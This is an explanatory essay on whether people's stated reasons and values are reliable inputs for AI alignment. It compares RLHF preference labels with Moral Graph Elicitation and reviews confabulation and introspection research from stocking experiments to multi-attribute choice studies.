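# Confabulated reasons, choice blindness and the elicitation of people's values

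## What is asked of people, and the case against trusting the answers

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. Nobody has managed to write these wants and values down as a formula, so the developers of chatbots and similar systems collect judgments from people and train the systems on them. Usually, a person reads two answers and picks the better one. Some researchers think such comparisons leave out most of what matters, and propose asking people what they value, in what situations, and why.

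Psychologists have reason to doubt the answers. In experiments since the 1970s, people have sincerely and fluently given reasons for their choices without knowing that something else had produced them. This is called confabulation. If people also confabulate about their values, an AI system that learns from their explanations will follow values that those people mistakenly believe they live by.

A thin preference is a choice between options, or a ranking of them, given without reasons. Thick elicitation, by contrast, means asking people to say what they value, in what situations and why, and using those statements as the input.

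### From a choice to a reward

The standard way to train on thin preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last updated November 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and fit another model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model, using those scores in place of people's judgments.

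The person doing the labelling sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight points, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but developers commonly cut this down to a binary signal before training. The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

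P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's in each pair, so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made.

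The formula has no term for an annotator's reasons. If one annotator picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks it because it is longer, their choices look the same in the data. The two reasons can be told apart only by looking for patterns across many thousands of pairs, and even that often fails.

People no longer supply all of these labels. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. He notes that the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest systems is unknown. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, people supply a written principle and a model uses it to compare two answers. Statements of value therefore already steer AI systems, but it is still unusual to gather them from the public, one person at a time, along with the reasoning behind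 them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both labels and loose principles. Someone may put career ahead of relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and the observable choice is the same. A principle such as "be helpful" does not settle what a chatbot should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper calls for "thick models of value", structured descriptions that distinguish values from addictions, fads and outside pressure, and that preserve people's reasons for their values.

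### Moral Graph Elicitation

The running example of thick elicitation here is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) introduced in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* It is meant to produce an alignment target, which is a body of information that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. The method ran on GPT-4, a model far behind those of late 2026, but Edelman and colleagues were still using the method as their main case study at the end of 2025.

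Klingefjord and colleagues define values in terms of attentional policies, which are criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. Many such criteria are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a close friend will check that it is open, and will also look for a place that allows intimacy. Only the intimacy connects the choice to something the person wishes to honour or cherish, a distinction that comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Klingefjord and colleagues call criteria of this kind constitutive, because the person regards attending to them as part of living well. A value is then a set of constitutive attentional policies that often go together in a shared kind of choice.

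The emphasis on attention goes back to an earlier draft, Edelman's *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (2021). Edelman observed that revealed preferences, which an analyst infers from people's choices rather than their statements, are hard to displace as a source of information because they are simple, apply everywhere, and come in fine detail. Any alternative would have to match these strengths, and Edelman proposed attention policies. The 2024 method also treats choosing as a kind of search, in which a person goes through the options and keeps or discards each one by some criterion. If choosing works that way, a list of what people attend to also gives the criteria they use to choose.

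In a talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) described three people who would all say they value honesty. One attends to how a statement feels in the body and whether they can fully stand behind it. Another watches for wording that might suggest something stronger than they intended. A third wants rigorous methods behind every claim. The method records these as three different values.

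To get down to this level, the researchers had a chatbot interview each participant. The participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in replying. First replies tended to be goals, rules or slogans, and the chatbot had four strategies for getting past them:

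- It usually started with similar choices, asking what the participant attends to when choosing by the value they are trying to describe.
- Faced with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
- If the participant had no answer, it could ask for a story from their own life in which they had lived by this value or one like it.
- If no story came to mind, it could ask about somebody the participant admires for embodying the value, and what that person would attend to.

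Once it had some attentional policies, the chatbot checked that they were constitutive and drafted a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of the policies. Klingefjord describes the list as the part that matters, and the title and summary as just generated text. One card from the parenting question, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. The participant could ask for changes until satisfied. The system also compared each new card with those already in the pool, and if it classified two as expressing the same value, it showed the participant the existing card.

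The cards alone don't determine which value a model should follow, so the participants also voted on which values were wiser than others. Value A counts as wiser than value B in some context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs to choose by B, for instance because A makes clear what was important about B. GPT-4 wrote short stories about fictional people moving from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. Participants agreed, for example, that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, since both serve a child's sense of achievement and curiosity serves it better. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew a link between the two cards. These links make up the moral graph. An algorithm designed for ranking web pages then picks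 the winning values for each context, counting support for A over B towards any value that people placed above A as well.

The trial had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. 97% reached a values card, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, which had 85 values and 100 links. These percentages are high for such an unfamiliar process, but the last two come from survey questions about how it seemed to participants. The researchers did not compare any participant's card with anything that participant had done.

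They did offer a reason for trusting the cards. They argue that values in this format are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate", because a person becomes familiar with a path of attention only by acting on the value regularly. Someone who has sat with frightened friends can say what they look out for more easily than someone repeating a campaign slogan.

### The objection in numbered steps

The worry about confabulation becomes easier to assess as an argument:

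1. A values card reports what a person attends to in making a certain kind of choice.
2. People often cannot report this, and sincerely give other reasons instead.
3. Neither the interview nor the person's approval of the card exposes the error.
4. An alignment target built on false reports does not carry people's values.

If all four premises hold, then to the extent that people misreport, the moral graph records what Americans find it natural to say about themselves. Each premise is open to some question, and some have much more support than others.

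Premise 1, that a card is a report, follows from the definition of an attentional policy. The report contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the person attended to a certain feature, and the other is that this attention helped determine their choice. A juror might truthfully remember attending to the evidence throughout a trial and still have based their vote on the defendant's manner. A card describes what someone chooses by only if both claims are true, and memory is much more reliable evidence for the first than for the second.

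Some cards also fit premise 1 badly. The opening question asked what ChatGPT should consider, which invites a recommendation at least as much as a description. A participant who reaches the question about an admired person is describing somebody else's attention, probably by guesswork. The claim about fabrication is affected too, because it depends on the person having lived by the value, and the interview can produce a card for someone who cannot think of a time when they did. Perhaps few participants' cards were produced this way. The objection is weaker to the extent that such statements are better understood as commitments than as reports, which is a large question of its own.

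Premise 2, that people often misreport, is the argument's main empirical claim. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts the two best-known results: Nisbett and Wilson found that people choosing among identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost and explained the choice by differences that did not exist, and Johansson and colleagues found that people would defend, as their own choice, a photographed face they had turned down. These results may not justify the word "often" for values interviews, because hardly anyone has thought about choosing between stockings or strangers' faces before, while a participant in a values interview is supposed to be talking about choices they have made repeatedly and cared about. The strength of the objection depends on how far the results apply to choices of that kind.

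The case for premise 3, that nothing in the process would expose the error, is rather strong, and the published evidence does little to weaken it. The argument about fabrication concerns well-meaning participants who have picked up a slogan. To test for this, Klingefjord and colleagues had a model rate how ideological each participant's opening message was, and found that those whose messages were ideological felt just as well represented by their values as everyone else. This result is reassuring about slogans but doesn't help with confabulation, because a person who confabulates believes the reason they give and will feel well represented by a card that repeats it.

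The complete interview the researchers published shows how this might happen. A participant begins by saying that the girl should not have an abortion, since life is sacred. The chatbot asks about a difficult decision in which faith had guided them. The participant recalls a time in college when they thought they were pregnant, and says they would have had an abortion even though they were already a Christian, because they were more concerned with themselves then. When asked what they attend to, they mention how others would feel, and how scared and worried they had been. The finished card is titled "Religious Adherence". One of its items is feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles, though the participant never mentioned loyalty or blessing. The card leaves out their concern for how others would feel.

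So the one decision described in the interview went against the value on the card. The participant's explanation is that they have matured in their faith and changed their mind since college. That may well be right, but the interview describes no later decision that would confirm it, and the participant's acceptance of the card can't confirm it either. That acceptance was also partial, since the participant objected twice to encouraging followers of other religions in their beliefs. The chatbot answered that the card would only guide its interactions with this participant, which seems inconsistent with the plan to build a shared target for a model that serves everyone. The participant then agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", a restriction that the published card does not contain. This single transcript may not be typical, but the researchers chose it as an example of the process getting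 from an ideological opening to a person's real value.

Other evidence also suggests that people's approval is a crude measure of how well a description of their values fits them. When the system had merged a participant's card with an existing one, 95% of those asked said that the merged card represented them well. Much of this agreement is to be expected, because the criteria for merging were strict, but nearly everyone approved of wording that had come from another person's interview. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied 20 people who had chatted with an AI companion for a month and then examined a description of their values that an AI drew from the conversations. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the AI's predictions of participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire matched their actual answers only moderately, with too much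 weight on self-direction and too little on tradition. It seems that people can find a description of their values persuasive even when it only roughly matches their own answers.

Premise 4 is that false reports make a bad target. Random errors in the reports would cancel out over 500 people, but if people tend to misreport in the same direction, towards reasons that sound considerate or principled, merging similar cards and voting on them will concentrate the error. The votes on wisdom don't protect against this, because the voters judge a story about a fictional person and don't know whether the person who first stated the value ever acted on it.

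A better reply to premise 4 is that a value may be worth following even if the person who stated it has never followed it. A man who describes patience beautifully but shouts at his children has still said something true about how to treat children. However, anyone who gives this reply has given up the claim that cards record how people choose, and needs another way to explain why the values on a person's cards are that person's own.

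### Two conclusions, and the premise that separates them

People draw two conclusions from the argument. The weaker one is that developers should keep thick elicitation but check what people say against what they do. The stronger one is that developers should drop thick elicitation and rely on people's choices.

Premises 1 to 4 support the weak conclusion, in proportion to how often people misreport. They do not get anyone to the strong one. A fault in one instrument is no reason to switch to another until somebody has shown that the other works better, so the strong conclusion needs a further premise:

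5. Choices are more reliable evidence of people's values than the reasons people state.

Those who cite the introspection experiments against thick elicitation tend to assume, without saying so, that people's choices are reliable even when their explanations aren't, perhaps because this looks obvious. But there is already evidence against taking it for granted, some of it from the labels that RLHF uses. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers, and on some trials the following page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such switches. This suggests that many labels record a preference too weak for the person to recognise a minute later. It does not show that the labels are wrong, since the original choices were recorded correctly and nobody switches answers in ordinary labelling. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026),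 in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that a good part of such data expresses no preference at all. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Lambert raises a different doubt. Because professional annotators work from detailed instructions, it is an open question whether they express their own values or their employer's. An annotator who follows the instructions perfectly makes very consistent choices, but those choices reveal nothing about what the annotator cares about.

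The weak conclusion also has a difficulty, though a smaller one. Checking statements against behavior is useful only if the developer can learn something from a mismatch. Suppose a father's card lists unhurried time with his children, but he spends dinner looking at his phone. He may have misdescribed what he values, or he may have described it correctly and still find the phone hard to put down. Edelman and colleagues would insist on the second possibility, since behavior reflects compulsion and pressure as well as values, and the record of his evenings can't rule it out. The check shows that the card and his behavior disagree, but someone still has to find out why.

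Klingefjord and colleagues want to use an explicit snapshot of what people care about, which anyone can inspect, instead of behavior. They contrast this with proposals in which an AI treats people as black boxes and infers what they want from what they do. Their reason is fair, since a developer can read a values card and trace it to an interview, while a reward model's score is opaque. But a readable statement can still be false, and inspecting the graph would not reveal a sincere mistake.

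### What "reliable" could mean

Premise 5 compares how reliable choices and reasons are. The answer depends on what "reliable" means, and people use the word in at least four senses: true to the cause of the choice, stable over time, predictive of conduct, and endorsed on reflection. A choice or reason can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another.

Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon reading a colleague's superb application. That evening her brother asks her to look over his own application letter, which is due the next day. It looks poor beside the colleague's, so she tells him it is weak and lists what is wrong with it. Had she read his letter first, she would have told him it was fine. When asked about this later, she says that when someone close to her wants an opinion, she attends to whether they can still act on what she tells them and whether they would feel betrayed to learn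 that she had held back. Her explanation would make a good values card, but it leaves out the colleague's application because she doesn't know that it affected her judgment.

Ruth's account mostly misses the cause of her choice. The order in which she read two letters tipped her verdict, and she never mentions it. Asking her more questions would not reveal this. A researcher would have to vary the reading order across many people like her and see whether their verdicts changed. Even so, her account need not be wholly false. The comparison explains why the letter struck her as weak, and her concern for what her brother could still use may explain why she said so instead of keeping quiet. Choices usually have more than one cause, and people can state one correctly while leaving out the rest.

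Whether her account is stable is a separate matter. If someone interviews Ruth again in three months and she lists the same things, her answer is stable, but it could still be a story she has grown used to telling. Yun and colleagues chose a well-known inventory of broad values, such as tradition and self-direction, partly because such values stay relatively constant through a person's life. A values card is far more specific, and what Ruth looks for when she reads a letter could change even if her broad values don't.

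The card can also be tested by how well it predicts what Ruth does. Over the next year, a friend shows her a short story, a neighbour asks about a paint colour and her manager wants comments on a speech. If the card is informative about Ruth, it should predict which of them will hear the truth better than a guess based on what most people would do. It could pass this test even if it is wrong about the evening with her brother, because having described herself as candid, she may try to live up to it. It could also fail systematically, if she is frank with family and flatters her manager. The obvious alternative is a forecast based only on her past choices, and nobody can say in advance which would be more accurate.

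Asking people whether they endorse a value is different again. Suppose someone tells Ruth how the colleague's application affected her verdict on the letter. She might say that she was unfair to the letter but still wants to be a person who tells people things while they have time to use them. In that sense the value is hers, whatever caused that one verdict. Or she might realize that she had mistaken irritation for principle, and drop the value. Either way, her answer means more than the yes she would have given at the end of a 15-minute interview, because she now knows something about what influenced her.

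The same four questions apply to a choice recorded without a reason. Suppose that instead of interviewing Ruth, a developer had shown her a blunt reply and a gentle one to her brother's letter, and recorded that she picked the blunt one. This label can't be wrong about why she picked it, because it gives no reason. But when a reward model trained on such labels scores blunt replies higher in general, that treats bluntness as the reason. If she picked the reply because of the order in which she read the two, the generalisation is as mistaken as Ruth's explanation, and harder to spot. The label might also be unstable, since on another evening she would have picked the gentle reply. It might predict little, and she might regret her choice.

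Premise 2 concerns only the first of these senses, truth to the cause. What a developer needs depends on the use. If an assistant will act in Ruth's place, it matters a lot that it can accurately predict what she would do. For a chatbot that answers strangers' questions about abortion, why one participant once made one choice seems less important than whether people still endorse the value when they know more. Klingefjord and colleagues want a target that the people it affects recognise and endorse, which confabulation threatens only indirectly. But they also defend their cards as the product of values that people have actually lived by, and confabulation threatens that claim directly.

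## Can people tell what moved them to choose?

Ruth could know the outcome of her judgment, that she found her brother's application letter weak and told him so that evening. She could also know which features she weighed, such as whether he still had time to act on her advice. Finally, she could know about outside influences on her verdict, but she had no idea that the superb application she had read that afternoon had affected it.

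Premise 2 of the objection is that people often can't report what they attend to when they choose, and sincerely give other reasons. The famous experiments behind it mostly tested whether people notice outside influences. A values card, though, lists features, so how much the experiments count against it depends on whether people who miss an outside influence also get the features wrong.

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own mental processes that an observer of the same behavior would lack. People can be right about their reasons without it. If Ruth assumes that any sister would care whether her advice came in time, she may be correct, but a stranger could have told the developer the same thing. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants true statements, but it does if the developer is interviewing 500 people to learn what each of them values. If strangers could have written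 the cards, the developer could have collected the same information faster without the interviews.

### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

Most of the modern debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed earlier research and added a series of small experiments. In the best known, the two psychologists posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The psychologists found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

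Another experiment shows more clearly what such results can prove about a single person. The researchers had 81 students memorize pairs of words, then asked them for quick associations. Students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pairs raised the average share of students who gave the target word, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but hardly any gave a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother uses it.

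If 20% of students give the target word with the cue and 10% give it without, then about half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be the full explanation. The experiment shows that the students as a group overlooked a cause, but not which of them confabulated. Even for a student whom the cue influenced, the mother's detergent may still have been part of the reason. Nisbett and Wilson similarly concede that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for the response, so people may often have been correct to call something else more important.

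An experiment about a teacher is more worrying for values cards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks and accent were essentially the same in both films, yet most who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version said that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. According to the researchers, the students' dislike of him had instead made them find those things irritating.

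These students overlooked an influence, and they also sincerely named a feature as their reason when their verdict had produced their attitude to that feature. In another experiment, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the passage's impact.

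Confabulation in this sense is milder than in neurology, where patients, often with memory disorders such as Korsakoff's syndrome, sincerely recount events that never happened. The shoppers at the stocking table had normal memories and knew what they had looked at and which pair they had picked. They were wrong about how one thing in front of them had affected their choice. The clinical cases show that people can give false accounts without meaning to deceive, but they don't show how often healthy people do so.

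It is unclear from the 1977 experiments how often people are wrong about what influenced them, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they thought people would be wrong. They acknowledged this, and reported that most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, while many they expected to be irrelevant had one. Their own predictions were no more accurate than the subjects' reports. That makes the selection less troubling, but the general claim about self-knowledge still rests on a small set of unusual situations.

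### Whether a stranger would have guessed the same

Nisbett and Wilson think that if people can't observe the causes of their choices, they explain them by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked had come. On this view, people are often right about themselves, but only when the shared theory is right. Outsiders using the same theory should therefore be right and wrong in the same cases.

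Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by having women read a long file on a candidate for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details: whether the candidate was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, said how details like these would affect such ratings.

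For intelligence, the readers' reports closely tracked the true effects, with a correlation of 0.94. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The women who had never seen the file did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the women who hadn't seen the file again did no better or worse. Across the four ratings, the two groups' reports correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99.

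The study's design has a serious weakness, which makes the result less damaging to introspection than it looks. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could calculate only how the spilled coffee changed the average rating. If it made the candidate more endearing to half of the readers and less so to the other half, the average effect would be close to zero, and a reader who correctly reported that the coffee had put her off would count as mistaken. In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued that the statistical tests were inappropriate, reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the women had access to their reasons.

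Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that similarity between readers' and outsiders' answers is a confounded test. If a reader sees her own reasons accurately and an outsider understands people well, they will give the same answer, and their agreement won't show that they reached it differently. Agreement on mistakes is harder to explain this way, so the three ratings on which both groups failed provide most of the evidence. Averaging over readers also matters most for those ratings.

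Nisbett and Wilson distinguished mental content from mental process. They granted that a person knows their own sensations, plans and emotions far better than an observer does, and that a person knows the focus of their attention at any moment. So even their sceptical theory gives reason to believe people about whether they attended to a feature. But according to the theory, people cannot observe whether this attention produced their choice.

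Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe a middle position that fits values cards rather well. A person might have access to what was on their mind when they decided, and then infer which of those things caused the decision. The inference could be good or bad. Nisbett and Wilson point out that it can go wrong when a vivid feature that had no effect on the decision misleads the person who noticed it, while an observer who ignores that feature gets the cause right. The juror who remembers attending to the evidence, but voted because of the defendant's manner, would be making this mistake.

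### What the shoppers got right

Smith and Miller first raised a more specific objection to the stocking experiment, and Newell and Shanks (2014) develop it in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a long review of claims about unconscious choice. Shoppers tend to look at goods one at a time, usually from left to right, and the original researchers confirmed that they did so in this experiment. A shopper might start on the left and prefer each new pair if it is no worse than the last. If she finds no pair worse than the one before it, she ends up with the pair on the far right. She is choosing by quality, and position affects only the order in which she looks.

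Newell and Shanks call position a distal cause of the shopper's choice and the comparison of quality the proximal cause, the one at work when she decides. They compare her with a woman who sees four apartments on four days and chooses the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to tell that woman that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, which would have been necessary to show that they were blind to their own reasons.

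The objection is better as an argument against the strong reading of the experiment than as a full explanation of the results. If everyone had followed the rule, everyone would have taken the last pair, but not everyone did. People also don't always favour the item on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* cites several experiments in which people favoured the middle when choosing among highlighter pens, chairs, chewing gum or pictures. A rule of preferring the latest item can't explain those results. Even the shopper who did follow the rule was wrong to believe that her pair was better than the others.

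If asked what she attends to when buying stockings, she would mention the knit, the sheerness and the weave. She probably does care about these whenever stockings differ, and they are what a values card would contain. Her choice is the misleading part of the record, because it looks like a preference for one product over three others when she really broke a tie without noticing.

A philosopher's commentary printed alongside Newell and Shanks goes further. It argues that shoppers have no good reason to prefer any of four identical pairs, so whatever reason they give will be wrong. The commentary compares this with testing colour vision in dim light and concluding that people can't see colours. Introspection may be highly reliable when there is a reason to find. The argument is good, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to defend values interviews, because it implies that hard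 cases, where there are reasons on both sides and none settles the matter, are also poor conditions for introspection. The opening questions in Moral Graph Elicitation included a very hard one, what to tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, when introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. A shopper might know that she is comparing one pair with the next, but not what made her start on the left or stop on the right. The article also argues that the sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. An interviewer who asks for an explanation afterwards gets what a person can remember or work out.

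Both points seem right about introspection, but they are less reassuring for anyone designing an elicitation method, because a values interview takes place after the event and asks what guides the person's choices. If the answers come from memory and reasoning, the designer needs to know how reliable memory and reasoning are, whatever philosophers call them.

Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they review, and that later experiments have clearly shown that people predict their own responses better than observers can. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness have weakened much of the research, but think the review understates the evidence for unconscious influence. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell admit that people may construct some reports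 after the decision, and that even when people report a reason at the time, it is hard to prove that the reason caused the decision. To address this problem, an experiment would have to measure what influenced each person's choices and compare it with what that person said.

### A hundred choices between homes

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with a total of 1,144 people. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described the homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and the researchers varied these from one choice to the next. Participants had to wait seven seconds before answering, to discourage clicking through. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each attribute, and these reports are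 the stated weights.

The fitted weights come from a model of the choices. In its standard form, the model scores each home by multiplying every attribute's value by the weight that the person gives it, and adding up:

V(home) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each *x* is how good the home is on one attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight of that attribute. The fitted weights are the ones that best account for the person's hundred choices. Because the researchers set the attributes, a large fitted weight on size means that changes in size affected what the person chose.

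Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, and earlier research went wrong by assuming that everyone did. The others seemed to take shortcuts: they decided by a single attribute, counted every attribute they cared about equally, or noted only which home was better on each attribute, not by how much.

Different weights can lead to different choices. Suppose home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Someone who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20 values A at 0.415 and B at 0.405, and so prefers A. Someone who gives each a weight of 1 values A at 0.7 and B at 1.2, and so prefers B. Both would truthfully say that they attend to size and the kitchen. A values card has no weights and no rule for combining its items, so these two people could approve identical cards and still disagree about which home to take.

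Morris and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating each person's stated weights with the fitted ones. The invented example below uses five attributes for brevity. The stated and fitted weights each average 0.4. The last three columns give each weight's distance from that average and the product of the two distances.

| Attribute | Stated weight | Fitted weight | Stated minus 0.4 | Fitted minus 0.4 | Product |
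|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 |
| Quiet street | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Garden | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Parking | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.30, and the squared distances add up to 0.40 each for the stated and fitted weights. The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of 0.40 × 0.40, which gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This renter has a good overall picture of how they chose but is badly wrong about the kitchen, which they rank second even though it hardly affected their choices. The correlation can be high despite a mistake of that size, and a card listing the renter's top two criteria would wrongly include the kitchen.

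For real participants, the average correlation was 0.80 when everyone saw the same set of homes and 0.86 when each person got a fresh set. In a study with real films, where participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked, it was 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and scored a perfect correlation just by naming it. Excluding people who relied on a single attribute lowered the averages only a little, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Leaving out the attributes that people said they had ignored also made little difference. With only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

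People were worse at saying how they had combined the attributes. After reading descriptions of the shortcuts, 35% and 36% of participants in the two home studies correctly identified their whole method, as did 47% in the film study. About 17% would have done so by guessing. Most people therefore got at least part of their method wrong, even though many of them knew what they had cared about.

The researchers then tested whether strangers could do as well as the choosers themselves. They paired each new participant with someone from the earlier studies, showed them that person's choices and paid them for guessing the weights and the method accurately, a bonus the original choosers had not received. The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'. So a stranger who has seen someone choose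 between homes a hundred times can work out much of what that person cares about, but misses most of it for films. The observers were also less likely than the choosers to name the right method.

Introspection may not explain all of the choosers' advantage. Morris and colleagues point out that someone could rely on a general belief about themselves, such as that they would hate a small home. They doubt that this explains the whole gap, because people with more experience of renting or of choosing films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically. For eliciting values, it hardly matters if some of the advantage comes from memory or general self-knowledge, because the person still knows something about their own choices that a paid and attentive stranger can't see.

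Decision scientists did not expect these results. When the researchers described the task to 147 of them, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the home studies. Three predicted 0.80, the highest forecast. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. On the method question, the experts' average forecast was 36%, almost exactly right, so their error was specific to how well people know what they weigh.

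People's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Neither tests of reasoning and attention nor questionnaires on how much insight people feel they have into themselves reliably predicted it. An interviewer can't identify the accurate participants by asking who feels sure of their reasons. Kozuch and Nichols found in surveys that people tend to overestimate their access to their own minds, particularly when it comes to decisions.

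### What the design leaves out

Participants in these studies had a lot of help. The table listed all nine attributes at every choice, and the questions afterwards listed them again, so nobody had to think up the relevant considerations or notice that something missing from the table had mattered. The researchers also told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it. Morris and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices in their own words before showing them the scales, which is much closer to a values interview, but they did not analyse those answers in the paper.

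The studies also contained no hidden influence for participants to miss. The researchers shuffled the order of the homes and of the attributes, and the fitted models had no term for position. A participant who leaned towards the home on the right would have looked slightly inconsistent, but would not have been scored as less accurate for failing to mention it. So the results don't contradict the stocking experiment. Someone can know that they care about size and still be unaware that they favour whatever they see last. The researchers suggest adding subtle visual cues in future studies to see whether people can report how the cues affect their choices.

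They are also cautious about social choices, since people may prefer not to know about their own biases, or may know and keep quiet. Someone deciding whether to visit a sick parent may have more cause for shame than someone choosing a home from a table, and has both a motive and plenty of material for a flattering account.

### Experts who were asked for their weights

Psychologists had compared professionals' stated and fitted weights for decades before Morris and colleagues, and had usually found weaker agreement. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers whose stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their stock selections. Each of the eight factors was the most important one according to at least one broker. People in these studies often overstate minor factors and understate major ones, which makes their decisions sound more balanced than they were.

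Some of the shortfall probably comes from the measurements. A doctor might treat high blood pressure and excess body weight as interchangeable signs because they usually occur together in real patients. Researchers often invent patients in whom such signs vary independently, which makes the statistical weight of each sign easier to estimate. The doctor might then go by blood pressure in one case and body weight in the next, and truthfully call both very important, while the fitted model gives each a moderate statistical weight. Researchers also estimate the statistical weights from hundreds of judgments, but take the doctor's stated weights from a single answer at the end.

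People do better when they only have to recognize their own policy. In one study that Newell and Shanks report, family doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later they saw 12 bar charts, one of which showed the weights fitted to their own decisions, and picked the three that seemed closest to their own. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is some evidence that people know more about their judgments than they can state when asked. But about half of the doctors left their own chart out, so a person's approval of a description does not prove that it is accurate.

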